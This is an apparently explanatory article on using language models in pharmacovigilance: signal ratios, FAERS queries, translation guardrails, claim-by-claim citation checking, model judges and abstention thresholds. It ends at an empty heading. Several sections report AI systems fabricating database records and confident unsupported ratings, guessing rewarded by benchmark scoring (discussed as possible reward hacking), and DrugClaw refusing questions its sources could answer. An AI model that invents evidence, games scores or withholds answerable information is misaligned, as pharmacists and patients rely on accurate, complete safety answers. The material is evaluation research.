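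A safety signal is evidence of a possible new link between a drug and a harm that is strong enough to investigate. Analysts look for signals by reading reports and by counting them. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares how often an event appears in reports about one drug and in reports about all the others:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Here *a* is the number of reports on the drug that mention the event and *b* is the number that don't, while *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. If 2 of 200 reports on drug X mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports on other drugs, the ratio is 1% / 0.5%, or 2. If a language model wrongly added liver failure to two more reports on drug X, the ratio would double to 4. If it instead omitted the event from the two real reports, the ratio would fall to 0. An older drug with 20,000 reports,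 200 of them mentioning liver failure, would also have a ratio of 2, but two invented cases would raise it only to 2.02. A few mistakes can therefore change the ratio much more for a new drug, because it has fewer reports.

A high ratio doesn't show that the drug caused the event. Analysts still have to rule out other explanations and test the link in independent data, such as trials or patient records.

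| Step | Possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | The model overlooks a journal article about a patient with liver failure. | There is no report for anyone to find. |
| Writing or translating the report | The model adds liver failure that the reporter never mentioned. | Analysts may pursue a false signal. |
| Coding the reaction | The model codes liver failure as raised liver enzymes. | Searches for liver failure miss the case. |
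| Removing duplicates | The model treats two patients as one. | The count is too low. |
| Answering a question | The assistant mistakes a failed search for an empty one. | The pharmacist gets a false "no reports", but the database is still correct. |

Dropped events are probably the hardest errors to notice, because nobody investigates a signal that never appeared. Analysts who investigate a false signal will reread the reports and may find the invented event. Early errors also spread when companies and regulators share the report.

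### What zero reports can mean

The FDA warns that the reports contain unverified observations and opinions. It also warns that they cannot show how often a reaction occurs, partly because the database does not record how many patients took the drug and many reactions go unreported.

A trial does have such a count. If a reaction affects a share *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. If none of the 300 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/300, or 1%.

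A similar calculation for voluntary reports also requires the number of patients who have taken the drug (*N*) and the share of cases that reach the database (*r*). The upper limit is then about 3/(*N* × *r*). The pharmacist knows neither, and plausible guesses give very different limits.

| Patients who have taken drug X | Share of cases reported | Upper limit on the risk, given zero reports |
|---|---|---|
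| 2,000 | 5% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.006% |

The share of cases that get reported can also change over time, for example when a drug gets media attention. Zero reports four months after approval could therefore mean that drug X is safe for the liver, that few people have taken it, or that doctors have seen cases and not reported them.

A count of zero can also be wrong. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked several systems how many FAERS reports of nausea there were for atenolol, a heart drug. The correct answer was 7,618. The agent Biomni answered 0, and DeepEvidence answered 5,016,555, the total for every drug in the database. Both had skipped a step that converts the drug's name into the form the database expects. A pharmacist might well doubt that atenolol had no reports of nausea, but the same error would be harder to notice for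 liver failure on a new drug, where zero reports would be plausible.

### Guardrails for case reports

In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tried to catch errors before they reach the database. The drug company GSK funded the study, which appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They trained a small language model to turn Japanese case reports into English narratives, then had drug-safety experts review 210 of the narratives.

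The translations were poor. The experts found at least one error in drug names in 59% of cases, in adverse events in 66%, and in dates or times in 60%. Current models would almost certainly translate better, but the study is still useful for its three guardrails, which check the model's input or output.

One guardrail looks for documents that aren't case reports. It turns each incoming document into a vector and measures its distance to the nearest case reports in the training data. In a test on genuine reports and 25 unsuitable texts, including 14 Wikipedia articles and 7 fake case reports, it rated the unsuitable text in a random pair of one genuine and one unsuitable text as more unusual about 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. This could help staff decide what to check first, but it isn't accurate enough to discard documents automatically, because a genuine report that it rejected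 might never reach the database.

The vocabulary guardrail compares the drug names in the original report with those in the translation, using GSK's drug dictionary. If *S* is the set of names in the source and *T* is the set in the translation, it flags the case whenever

(*S* \ *T*) ∪ (*T* \ *S*) ≠ ∅

The guardrail looks for drug names that appear in only the source or only the translation. A name found only in the translation may have been invented, and one found only in the source may have been lost. The dictionary also links brand names to generic ones, so a legitimate change between them doesn't raise an alarm. The guardrail checks adverse events the same way against MedDRA.

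In 20 randomly chosen cases, the guardrail caught every drug name that the experts had marked as a spontaneous invention. Hakim and colleagues regard such inventions as "never events", errors so serious and preventable that a system should rule them out. The test is too small to show that the guardrail does so, because even if all 20 cases had contained an invented name, it could still miss up to about 15% of them by the 3/*n* rule.

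The check on adverse events was much less useful. It often failed to match events even in the human translations, so staff would have to review many false alarms. These failures may occur because people describe reactions in ordinary words that aren't in MedDRA.

A vocabulary check also can't see errors that leave the same terms in both texts. All three translations below would pass.

| Error | Original report | Translation |
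|---|---|---|
| Swapped drugs | Liver failure began on drug Y, and the doctor switched the patient to drug X. | Liver failure began on drug X, and the doctor switched the patient to drug Y. |
| Lost negation | The patient took drug X and did not develop liver failure. | The patient took drug X and developed liver failure. |
| Wrong number | Liver failure began 60 days after the first dose of drug X. | Liver failure began 6 days after the first dose of drug X. |

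The swapped drugs are an example of misattributed evidence. Hakim and colleagues mention another serious error that their system doesn't address, which is misreporting whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug.

Misspellings caused problems in the test. If a translation spells a drug's name correctly once and wrongly elsewhere, the guardrail ignores the misspelling because the correct spelling matches the source. It would also ignore any drug missing from the dictionary, so GSK would have to add new drugs promptly.

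The last guardrail highlights words that the model was unsure about. For each token, it calculates the entropy of the model's predictions:

*H* = −∑ᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is low when the model strongly favors one token and high when it considers many about equally likely. The software highlights the tokens with the highest entropy so that a reviewer can check them.

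Translations that the experts judged clinically accurate had higher average entropy than inaccurate ones, the opposite of what we would expect. The researchers suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it got wrong. These averages don't show whether the highlighted words within a report are the wrong ones, and the paper gives only one example where they are. Until someone tests this properly, reviewers shouldn't assume that unhighlighted text is safe.

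### DrugClaw and questions with no data

Wang and colleagues' DrugClaw answers questions about drugs from a fixed registry of 57 sources, including FAERS, FDA labels and ChEMBL (a database of laboratory measurements). DrugClaw's answers list and link to the records they are based on. When asked about nausea on atenolol, it gave a figure of 7,619, one more than expected because the database had changed during the day.

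Its faster "linear" mode searches once and answers. In "graph" mode, a language model scores the evidence and draft answer for sufficiency from 0 to 1. The score depends on whether the evidence covers every part of the question, whether records support the numbers in the answer, how good the sources are and whether they agree. If the score is below 0.7, the system can search once more, and if it is still too low, the system searches the web, so this mode isn't limited to the registry. Graph mode used the web for 24% of the test questions, and its citations on those questions were less reliable.

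The test, DrugAudit, has 3,772 questions. The researchers took records from the databases and, for each one, had Claude Opus 4.7 write a question that the record would answer. For 917 of the questions, the right answer is that the database has no data.

One of these asks what ChEMBL reports about the effect of amiodarone, a heart drug, on the protein EGFR. ChEMBL has no such record. DrugClaw replied, "I don't know." Biomni reported that amiodarone inhibited EGFR activity at a concentration of 10 micromolar, named the cell type and gave a record number, 60162. The units and cell type were plausible, but the record did not exist. Biomni invented a laboratory result, and an agent could make up a FAERS case report in the same way.

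According to the paper, DrugClaw was usually right when it refused to answer. Among scored refusals, the data was truly absent in 91% of cases in linear mode and 97% in graph mode, compared with 1% to 5% for the other systems. The table shows the main comparisons. Its last column counts a correct answer as 1 and a partly correct one as 0.5.

| System | Questions refused | Scored refusals that matched a true absence | Average score on "no data" questions |
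|---|---|---|---|
| DrugClaw, linear | 41.1% | 91.1% | 0.97 |
| DrugClaw, graph | 48.3% | 96.6% | 0.96 |
| DeepEvidence | 37.3% | 1.3% | 0.67 |
| Biomni | 49.0% | 1.5% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 without tools | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.48 |
| ToolUniverse | 87.9% | 4.3% | 0.28 |

The 91% and 97% are misleading because the researchers dropped every answer for which the grading model failed to give a readable verdict. This removed about 30% of answers in linear mode and 47% in graph mode. Linear mode refused about 1,550 questions, but only 917 questions had no data, so at most 59% of its refusals can have been right. For graph mode, the same calculation gives at most 50%. DrugClaw therefore withheld hundreds of answers that its sources contained.

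The percentages also don't show how often a system failed to recognize that data was missing. A system that refused ten questions, nine of them correctly, would score 90% even if it had invented records for a thousand others. The scores on the "no data" questions, where DrugClaw did very well, are better evidence of such failures, although they also leave out unreadable verdicts.

These scores also suggest that the comparison with the other systems is unfair. Biomni's 1.5% amounts to fewer than 30 correct refusals, yet its score on the 917 "no data" questions is equivalent to getting about half of them right. It presumably answered most of those by stating that the database had no such record, which the researchers didn't count as a refusal. That answer is better for a pharmacist than "I don't know", which could also mean that the search had failed.

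It is unclear how much the sufficiency score contributes, because Linear mode doesn't use it but did about as well on the "no data" questions. A simpler explanation is that DrugClaw's searches are usually accurate and that it answers "I don't know" when they return nothing.

DrugClaw also had an advantage because the researchers built the questions with the same search tools that it uses. If one of those tools wrongly returned nothing, the test could treat the information as truly absent and then reward DrugClaw for repeating the mistake. When the researchers counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, graph mode's overall score for answers and citations fell to 0.504, slightly below the 0.513 for GPT-5 without tools. Linear mode stayed ahead of GPT-5, at 0.548.

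Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the registry may lack recently approved drugs. They suggest a web-only mode for those, but did not test it.

### Missing evidence on liver injury

In *Confident but unsupported*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to rate the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. Each model answered both from memory and from a set of PubMed abstracts, and the researchers repeated every question three times.

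For 38 of the drugs, the abstracts contained no direct evidence about liver injury. When the five models answered from memory, they declined to rate these drugs only 5% to 33% of the time. All five gave confident low-risk ratings to some drugs that reference databases link to liver injury. When the models were given the abstracts, the prompt included the number of directly relevant records and required them to abstain or express uncertainty if there were none. They then abstained for all 38 drugs.

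This shows that the models could follow the rule, but not that they could recognize missing evidence, because the software had already identified it for them. The software had also missed direct evidence for five of the 14 drugs that had it, which the researchers found when they searched PubMed again. An assistant following the rule would have reported insufficient evidence for those five, even though published studies existed.

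That is still safer than reassurance from memory, provided the assistant says in its answer what it searched. The search covered only titles and abstracts, so a pharmacist who knew this could check the drug's label or the full papers.

Some of the low-risk ratings may have been reasonable. Two experts reviewed 24 of them, and one considered all 24 clinically reasonable. The other disagreed with two and objected to the wording of a third, which combined a risk score of zero with high confidence.

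### What regulators expect of companies

CIOMS recommends that companies match their oversight to the risk, which depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do and whether a person checks the output. By this standard, a tool that suggests MedDRA terms to a trained coder needs less oversight than one that closes possible signals by itself.

Companies should also set acceptable levels of performance in advance, test the system under realistic conditions and keep checking its quality once it is in use. CIOMS asks them to disclose when and how they use AI, and to review examples of its mistakes as well as its average scores.

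A random sample may contain too few rare events to test a system, so CIOMS suggests adding more. This advice is especially relevant to invented reactions and false zeros. Under the 3/*n* rule, a company that checked 300 randomly chosen reports and found no invented events could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1%. In a database that receives two million reports a year, 1% would be 20,000 reports. A better test would deliberately include reports that are easy to misread, searches that fail and questions with no matching record.

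CIOMS also summarizes the European Medicines Agency's 2024 paper on AI, which makes the company that markets a drug responsible for validating and monitoring its models and documenting their performance. The company must include the models in its pharmacovigilance system even if a vendor built them. The agency accepts that some drug-safety uses, such as scoring the severity of reports, may allow a more flexible approach.

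In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA takes a similar approach to risk. It asks companies to define the question that a model will answer and how much a decision will depend on the answer, then to plan, carry out and document tests of whether the model is good enough. The draft covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not AI that only makes operations more efficient. A tool that speeds up data entry could also affect a decision about drug X's safety if it drops liver failure from two reports on the drug.

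## Checking each claim against its source

A company that has to show that its system is good enough needs a way to score the system's answers. A single grade for a whole answer can hide one dangerous sentence among nine sound ones, so many evaluators score each claim separately. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, find the passage that the answer cites or, if it cites none, the retrieved passage that fits best.
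3. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total to get a support score.

Suppose the pharmacist's assistant writes five claims under the heading "Drug X and liver failure" and cites papers on drug Y for all of them. The last column of the table adds a check on which drug each cited passage is about.

| Claim | What the papers on drug Y say | Label | Label with drug check |
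|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug can raise liver enzymes." | Y raised liver enzymes in some patients. | Supports | Does not address |
| "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking it." | Three patients on Y did. | Supports | Does not address |
| "One of the three died." | All three recovered. | Contradicts | Does not address |
| "An acetaminophen overdose can also cause liver failure." | All three had taken an overdose, a known cause of liver failure. | Supports | Supports |
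| "No trial of the drug reported liver failure." | Nothing. | Does not address | Does not address |
| **Support score** | | **3/5 = 60%** | **1/5 = 20%** |

Only one claim keeps its support, and it isn't about drug X. The contradiction disappears too, because the recovery of patients on Y can't refute a claim about patients on X. The claim about liver enzymes loses its support even though it is true of X.

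To run the drug check, a program first replaces "the drug" and "it" in the claim with the drug name implied by the heading. It then identifies the drug in the passage and compares the two names using a drug dictionary, as GSK's vocabulary guardrail does. The same method works for diseases, patients and hospital admissions. It is harder to apply when the passage names several drugs or describes a whole class that includes the drug in the claim.

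The score also depends on how the program splits the answer. If it treated the three patients and the death as one claim, that claim would be contradicted, and the score without the drug check would fall from 3/5 to 2/4. For *MedRAGChecker*, a claim-level checker for medical RAG, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 split answers into short statements that keep any negation, doubt or condition, such as "may cause" instead of "causes". They then trained smaller models to do the same. The best of these matched GPT-4.1's lists poorly (an F1 score of 24 out of 100), partly because a match required similar wording, but human raters gave most of the smaller models' lists nearly full marks. Two reasonable lists of claims can differ a lot, so support scores from different checkers are not directly comparable.

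### How much of the source to read

A checker can compare a claim with the cited quotation alone or with everything the model received. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how much this choice matters. They gave 14 models sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions written from those guidelines. The models had to follow every claim with a quotation copied word for word. The table shows four of the models.

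| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that their quotations fully support | Claims that the quotations or the wider sections support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Claude Opus 5 looks half as reliable as GPT-5.4 when the checker reads only the models' quotations, but not far behind when it reads the full sections. Most of Claude's shortfall came from quoting too little. For example, it wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but not the week, so a clinician who read only the quotation could not confirm when to start.

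The researchers scored whole sentences, and longer sentences were fully supported less often. Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, but it also scored lower among sentences of similar length. The figures in the last column are less certain than the others because they come from a language model. The model was instructed to look for missing support, but it may have accepted weak evidence.

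### Matching quotations

A program can check whether a quotation is genuine without using a language model. Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, present a system that predicts outcomes such as death within a year from a patient's record. It explains each prediction with five factors, each of which has a quotation from the record. To check a quotation, a program slides it along the source note and finds the stretch *w* that matches best:

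score = 100 × max over *w* of LCS(quotation, *w*) / length of quotation

Here *w* has the same length as the quotation, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order. A quotation passes if it scores at least 90, which allows for small differences in punctuation and spacing.

This check catches invented quotations and loose paraphrases. When GPT-4o-mini received patients' whole records, all five quotations passed in 24.9% of its explanations of mortality predictions. When it received the shorter evidence that EviGen selected, all five passed in 72.9%.

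The tolerance lets some serious errors through. The sentence "Three patients developed acute liver failure while taking drug Y." has 65 characters. If a model quoted it with X in place of Y, 64 of them would still match, giving a score of 98. Real drug names differ by more letters, but a 200-character quotation can have 20 mismatches and still pass. A 60-character quotation could also lose the word "not" and pass with a score of 93. Requiring an exact match would prevent these errors but would also reject quotations with trivial differences.

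Even an exact match shows only that the words are in the source. One EviGen explanation accurately quoted a description of a heart patient's changing weight, but it also mentioned declining exercise tolerance, which the quotation did not. Li and colleagues do not report comparing the matching program with expert reviewers. Experts would add little when a match is exact, but they could help decide whether 90 is a safe threshold.

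Pawlik and Deniziak (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI Through Citation Enforced Prompting in RAG Systems*, checked sentences against the retrieved text by comparing the word fragments they shared. When they prompted models to reason step by step like a physician, this check flagged 95% to 100% of sentences as unsupported. Some of those sentences probably did go beyond the retrieved text, but readers can't tell which ones when nearly all are flagged. The check would also tend to pass a sentence that copied the source but named the wrong drug.

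### Models trained to compare texts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. A model trained for it takes a passage and a claim and estimates the probability that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. It can recognize a paraphrase that a word-matching program would reject, and it can be small enough to run on a hospital's own computers.

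Ji and colleagues trained four small medical models on labels from GPT-4.1 and combined their outputs. The combination agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but mostly because it was good at recognizing passages that did not address the claim. Its F1 score was 95 out of 100 for those passages, 53 for passages that supported the claim and only 41 for passages that contradicted it, the category that matters most for safety.

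Those figures measure agreement with another model, not with experts. In a separate test, two raters with biomedical training scored answers to 100 questions for correctness. The share of supported claims had only a moderate correlation with their scores (0.47). However, the raters did not agree much with each other (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and an answer can be faithful to its sources without being correct.

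Training on artificial errors can also make a checker seem more accurate than it is. For EviGen, Li and colleagues trained a small model on explanations into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted mistakes. The model separated correct steps from altered ones almost perfectly (0.978, where 0.5 is chance). They then had it rank ten unaltered explanations for each of 300 patients. GPT-4o judged whether the reasoning in each explanation followed from its quotations, and passed 42% of the lowest-ranked explanations and 54% of the rest. The model could pick out some of the worst explanations, but far less accurately than the first test suggested.

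### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job from written instructions. It can also identify which part of a claim lacks support, which helps when a claim is only partly right.

Studies usually measure its agreement with people by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If experts find that 95% of claims have support, a judge that always answers "supported" agrees with them 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. This is a reason for caution about the raw agreement of 68% to 99% on medical safety questions that *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites from earlier work.

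Zhang and colleagues' guideline study used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge. Two people labeled 70 claims without seeing its verdicts. The model's kappa was 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other, and their kappa with each other was 0.85. The sample was small and both people had co-written the paper, but the result shows that a good model can compare a sentence with a short quotation about as reliably as a person.

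Agreement between judges can be much worse on messier material. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o check the same claims against the same passages. Their kappa was 0.84 for questions based on research abstracts, but 0.13 for questions patients had posted on Reddit. In one small model's answers to the Reddit questions, GPT-4.1 labelled 52.1% of claims as contradicting the evidence, while GPT-4o labelled 5.6% that way. A published rate from either judge would therefore have depended more on the judge than on the answers.

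Deka and Singh had two people and two language models rate evidence written by models that were checking health claims. At least three of the four raters agreed in only 45% of cases on whether the evidence gave support. Deka and Singh based their main results on cases where both people agreed, and did not use a model to settle the others. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* and found that model judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. A model's agreement with experts on one task is therefore weak evidence about its reliability on another.

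### Checks against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "aspirin – associated with – Reye's syndrome". MedRAGChecker combines its text-comparing models with a graph of drugs, genes and diseases. It turns each claim into a subject, a relation and an object, finds the nearest entries in the graph, and estimates how plausible the link is. It then combines the text score *t* with the graph score *g*:

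logit(combined score) = β · logit(*t*) + (1 − β) · logit(*g*)

where logit(*p*) = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and β sets the weight of the text.

Checking claims against a knowledge graph as well as the retrieved text can catch a dangerous claim that the text seems to support. In Ji and colleagues' example, an answer recommends aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. The retrieved passage says that aspirin reduces fever, but also warns about Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness in such children. The text models gave the claim a score of 0.93, which fell to 0.20 because the graph links aspirin to Reye's syndrome.

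Human raters examined claims where adding the graph had changed the result. The checker's labels matched theirs 63.4% of the time without the graph and 69.8% with it, so the graph seems to help, but only a little. If the two versions had given different labels every time, at most one could have matched the raters' label for each claim, and the percentages could not have added up to more than 100%. They add up to 133%, so the two versions must have given the same label to at least a third of the claims, presumably where only the score had crossed the threshold for support.

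It also introduces errors. The program matches names by spelling, and reviewers found that it chose the right entry for 78% of subjects and 76% of objects. After a wrong match, the program would compare a claim about one drug with facts about another.

The graph dates from 2020, so it can't contain drug X. When the program finds no match, it relies on the text alone. A graph is also a poor test of a new side effect of an old drug, because nobody has added the link yet. A faithful claim about a real safety signal could then get a low score.

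### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, so a judge may make the same factual errors as the model that wrote the answer. If both associate drug X with the side effects of its class, the judge might accept a paper on drug Y, from the same class, as support for a claim about X. Judges can also favor long answers or the output of related models. Of the 134 studies Li and colleagues reviewed, 90 used a judge from OpenAI.

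A language model can catch an error as a judge that it would have made when answering, because the judge has the claim and the passage in front of it and doesn't need to recall anything. The guideline study supports this. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged its own answers along with other models' answers, and rated the support for GPT-5.4's claims well above that for its own. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the judging with GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, agreement with the original verdicts (kappa) was 0.79 and 0.65, respectively, and they saw no sign that judges favored their own company's models.

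Using judges from three companies reduces the concern about favoritism more than the concern about shared mistakes. All three could overlook the wrong drug, and their agreement would then be falsely reassuring. A high average rate of agreement with experts can also hide the problem. Suppose that 5 of 100 claims use evidence about the wrong drug, and a judge misses four of them but gets everything else right. It agrees with experts on 96% of claims but misses 80% of the errors that the pharmacist most needs it to catch.

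A more direct test would be to take claims that a passage supports, change only the drug's name in the passage, and count how often the judge still finds support. Evaluators can also run the drug check with a dictionary, which doesn't depend on what a language model learned in training.

### Changing only the evidence

A high support score doesn't show that a model used the passages, because it may have answered from memory and happened to agree with them. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, test for this by running the same prompt with and without the evidence. If *H*₀ is the rate of unsupported claims without the evidence and *H*₁ is the rate with it, their definition amounts to

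index = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / *H*₀

An index of 1 means that the evidence removed every unsupported claim, and 0 means that it made no difference. They also measure how similar the two answers are. Three invented models show why both measures are necessary:

| Model | *H*₀ | *H*₁ | Index | Similarity of the two answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 8% | 0.9 | Low | It invents claims without evidence but uses evidence when it has some. |
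| B | 10% | 8% | 0.2 | Low | It mostly declines to answer without evidence. |
| C | 10% | 8% | 0.2 | High | It writes much the same answer from memory either way. |

All three have the same support score when they receive the evidence (92%), but only model C ignores it.

Gonehal and colleagues tested four models on 119 lung cancer cases. When the models had the evidence, 81.9% to 93.2% of their claims were supported, while the index ranged from 0.336 to 0.984. GPT-5.4 mini had a low index because, like model B, it tended to refuse when it had no evidence. To avoid self-preference, the researchers used a judge that was not among the models tested. Its kappa with the consensus of two experts was 0.64, compared with 0.71 between the experts, so small differences in the index may not mean much.

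The index also reversed the order of two Gemini models. With the evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash had more support for its claims (93.2%) than a preview of Gemini 3 Flash (81.9%). Without it, Gemini 3 Flash made unsupported claims in 91.5% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 64.8%. The paper presents this as a reversal of their safety ranking, but a high index doesn't make a model safer, because it can result from inventing a great deal when evidence is missing, as model A does. The pharmacist's search about drug X found nothing relevant, so the rate without evidence is probably the better guide to what the assistant will do.

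### How often researchers run these checks

Most published evaluations leave out at least one of these tests. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 health care studies from a literature search up to May 2026.

| What the study did | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measured whether answers were faithful to the evidence | 41 | 26.1% |
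| Verified evidence at a fine-grained level | 22 | 14.0% |
| Tested the search separately | 47 | 29.9% |
| Tested the system only offline | 140 | 89.2% |

Many studies also leave the quality of the judging unclear. Only 26 of the 94 studies with human evaluators reported how well the evaluators agreed with each other, and only 15 of the 41 studies that used language models as judges reported any measure to control bias.

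Offline tests use questions that researchers prepared in advance, often from documents that contain the answers. They can allow fair comparisons between systems, but they may include few questions like the pharmacist's, about a drug newer than the index. Only 17 of the 157 studies tested a system prospectively, in a clinical workflow or after deployment.

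## Deciding when to withhold an answer

When a check finds weak support for an answer, the system can show all of it, show part of it, or abstain. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points, where *t* is between 0 and 1. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

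*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t* / (1 − *t*)

The expected score is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence above which the system should answer. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the system should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.5, so it should answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose this scoring rule for tests of language models. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", which amounts to setting *t* at 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. They argue that training models to do well on such tests teaches them to guess.

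Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One declines the other 30, while the other guesses and gets 6 of them right. The usual scoring, which counts only correct answers, puts the guesser ahead, 76 to 70. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, the cautious model still scores 70, but the guesser scores 76 − 24 × 9 = −140. Adding retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess under the usual scoring, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

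The argument shows that guessing raises test scores, but not how much of models' guessing the tests cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but do not separate their effects in an experiment. The human ratings that guide a model's training also create pressure to guess. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident answers, and new scoring rules for tests would not change that.

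A single penalty also treats all errors alike, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) reports that models with the same accuracy can differ tenfold in how often they make catastrophic errors. A clinical operator could set a higher *t* for questions about liver failure than for questions about approval dates.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the prompt, which assumes that a model can apply it. Moon (2026) tested this assumption in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, using 500 general-knowledge questions and 12 versions of small open models. When the stated threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the models' abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have made them abstain more.

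The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. At a threshold of 0.75, average abstention rose from 20% to 91% when Moon added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 still made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that a required status line works well because it gives the model a named alternative to answering. Since abstention depends so heavily on the prompt's wording, frequent abstention is not evidence of good judgment.

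Moon also trained one model to follow thresholds. At a threshold of 0.75, the model answered about 1% of questions, but it answered over 93% when the prompt included "Keep your reply to a few words". An operator who made a harmless-looking change to a prompt could lose the safeguard without noticing.

These models are far weaker than the best current ones. Moon notes that in a later test by Kalai's team, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four still scored worse than a model that never answered. It therefore seems safer to have separate software apply the threshold, if it has a usable estimate of *p*.

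### Coverage and risk

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three quantities that people can confuse when they report improvements. *Coverage* is the share of questions the system answers. The *error rate among answers* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Multiplying the two gives the *error rate per question*, which is the share of all submitted questions that the system answers wrongly.

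Suppose the pharmacist's assistant gives each answer a confidence score and shows only those above a cutoff. The table uses 100 invented questions, 78 of which the assistant would get right if it answered them all.

| Cutoff | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Error rate per question | Right answers withheld | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
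| None | 100% | 22% | 22% | 0 | 56 | −120 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 8 | **60** | −20 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 6.7% | 4% | 22 | 52 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2.5% | 1% | 39 | 38 | **30** |

The best cutoff depends on how much harm an error would do, and the safest cutoff in the table withholds half of the right answers. An error rate means little without coverage, the share of questions the system answers, because a system can reach zero errors by refusing every question.

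### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The table lists five signals the confidence score could be based on, and how each could miss the false claim that three patients had liver failure on drug X, when they were taking drug Y.

| Signal | What it measures | How it could miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Search score | Similarity between the question and the passages | The papers on Y closely match the question. |
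| Sufficiency judgment | Whether a second model finds that the passages answer the question | The second model overlooks the drug's name. |
| Repeated answers | Whether the model gives the same answer each time | It misreads the same paper in the same way every time. |
| Self-assessment | How likely the model rates its own answer to be right | It repeats its mistake when it reviews the answer. |
| Attention | How strongly the model drew on particular source sentences | It drew strongly on a real sentence about Y. |

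A sufficiency judgment is the most promising of these for the pharmacist because it can directly test whether any passage concerns drug X. It would be more reliable if the drug-dictionary check came first, so that the second model only had to judge whether a passage that names X addresses liver failure.

Asking a model the same question several times is a good way to expose facts that it makes up afresh each time. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A program can group the answers by meaning and abstain if no group has a clear majority, though every extra answer adds cost and delay.

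A model's self-assessment needs correction before a system can use it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters tended to answer unless its confidence was below about 39%. By the formula above, that cutoff is right only if the penalty for an error is about 0.6 points, which is far too low for most clinical questions.

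Moon had a small model rate its own answers and withheld those rated below 0.75. The scoring deducted 3 points for each error. With the raw ratings, the average score was −0.89 per question, much worse than never answering. Moon then calibrated the ratings so that, for example, about 80% of answers rated 0.8 were right. The average score was still slightly negative after calibration with 100 labeled questions, but rose to +0.02 with 200 and +0.04 with 2,540.

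### Attention to the source

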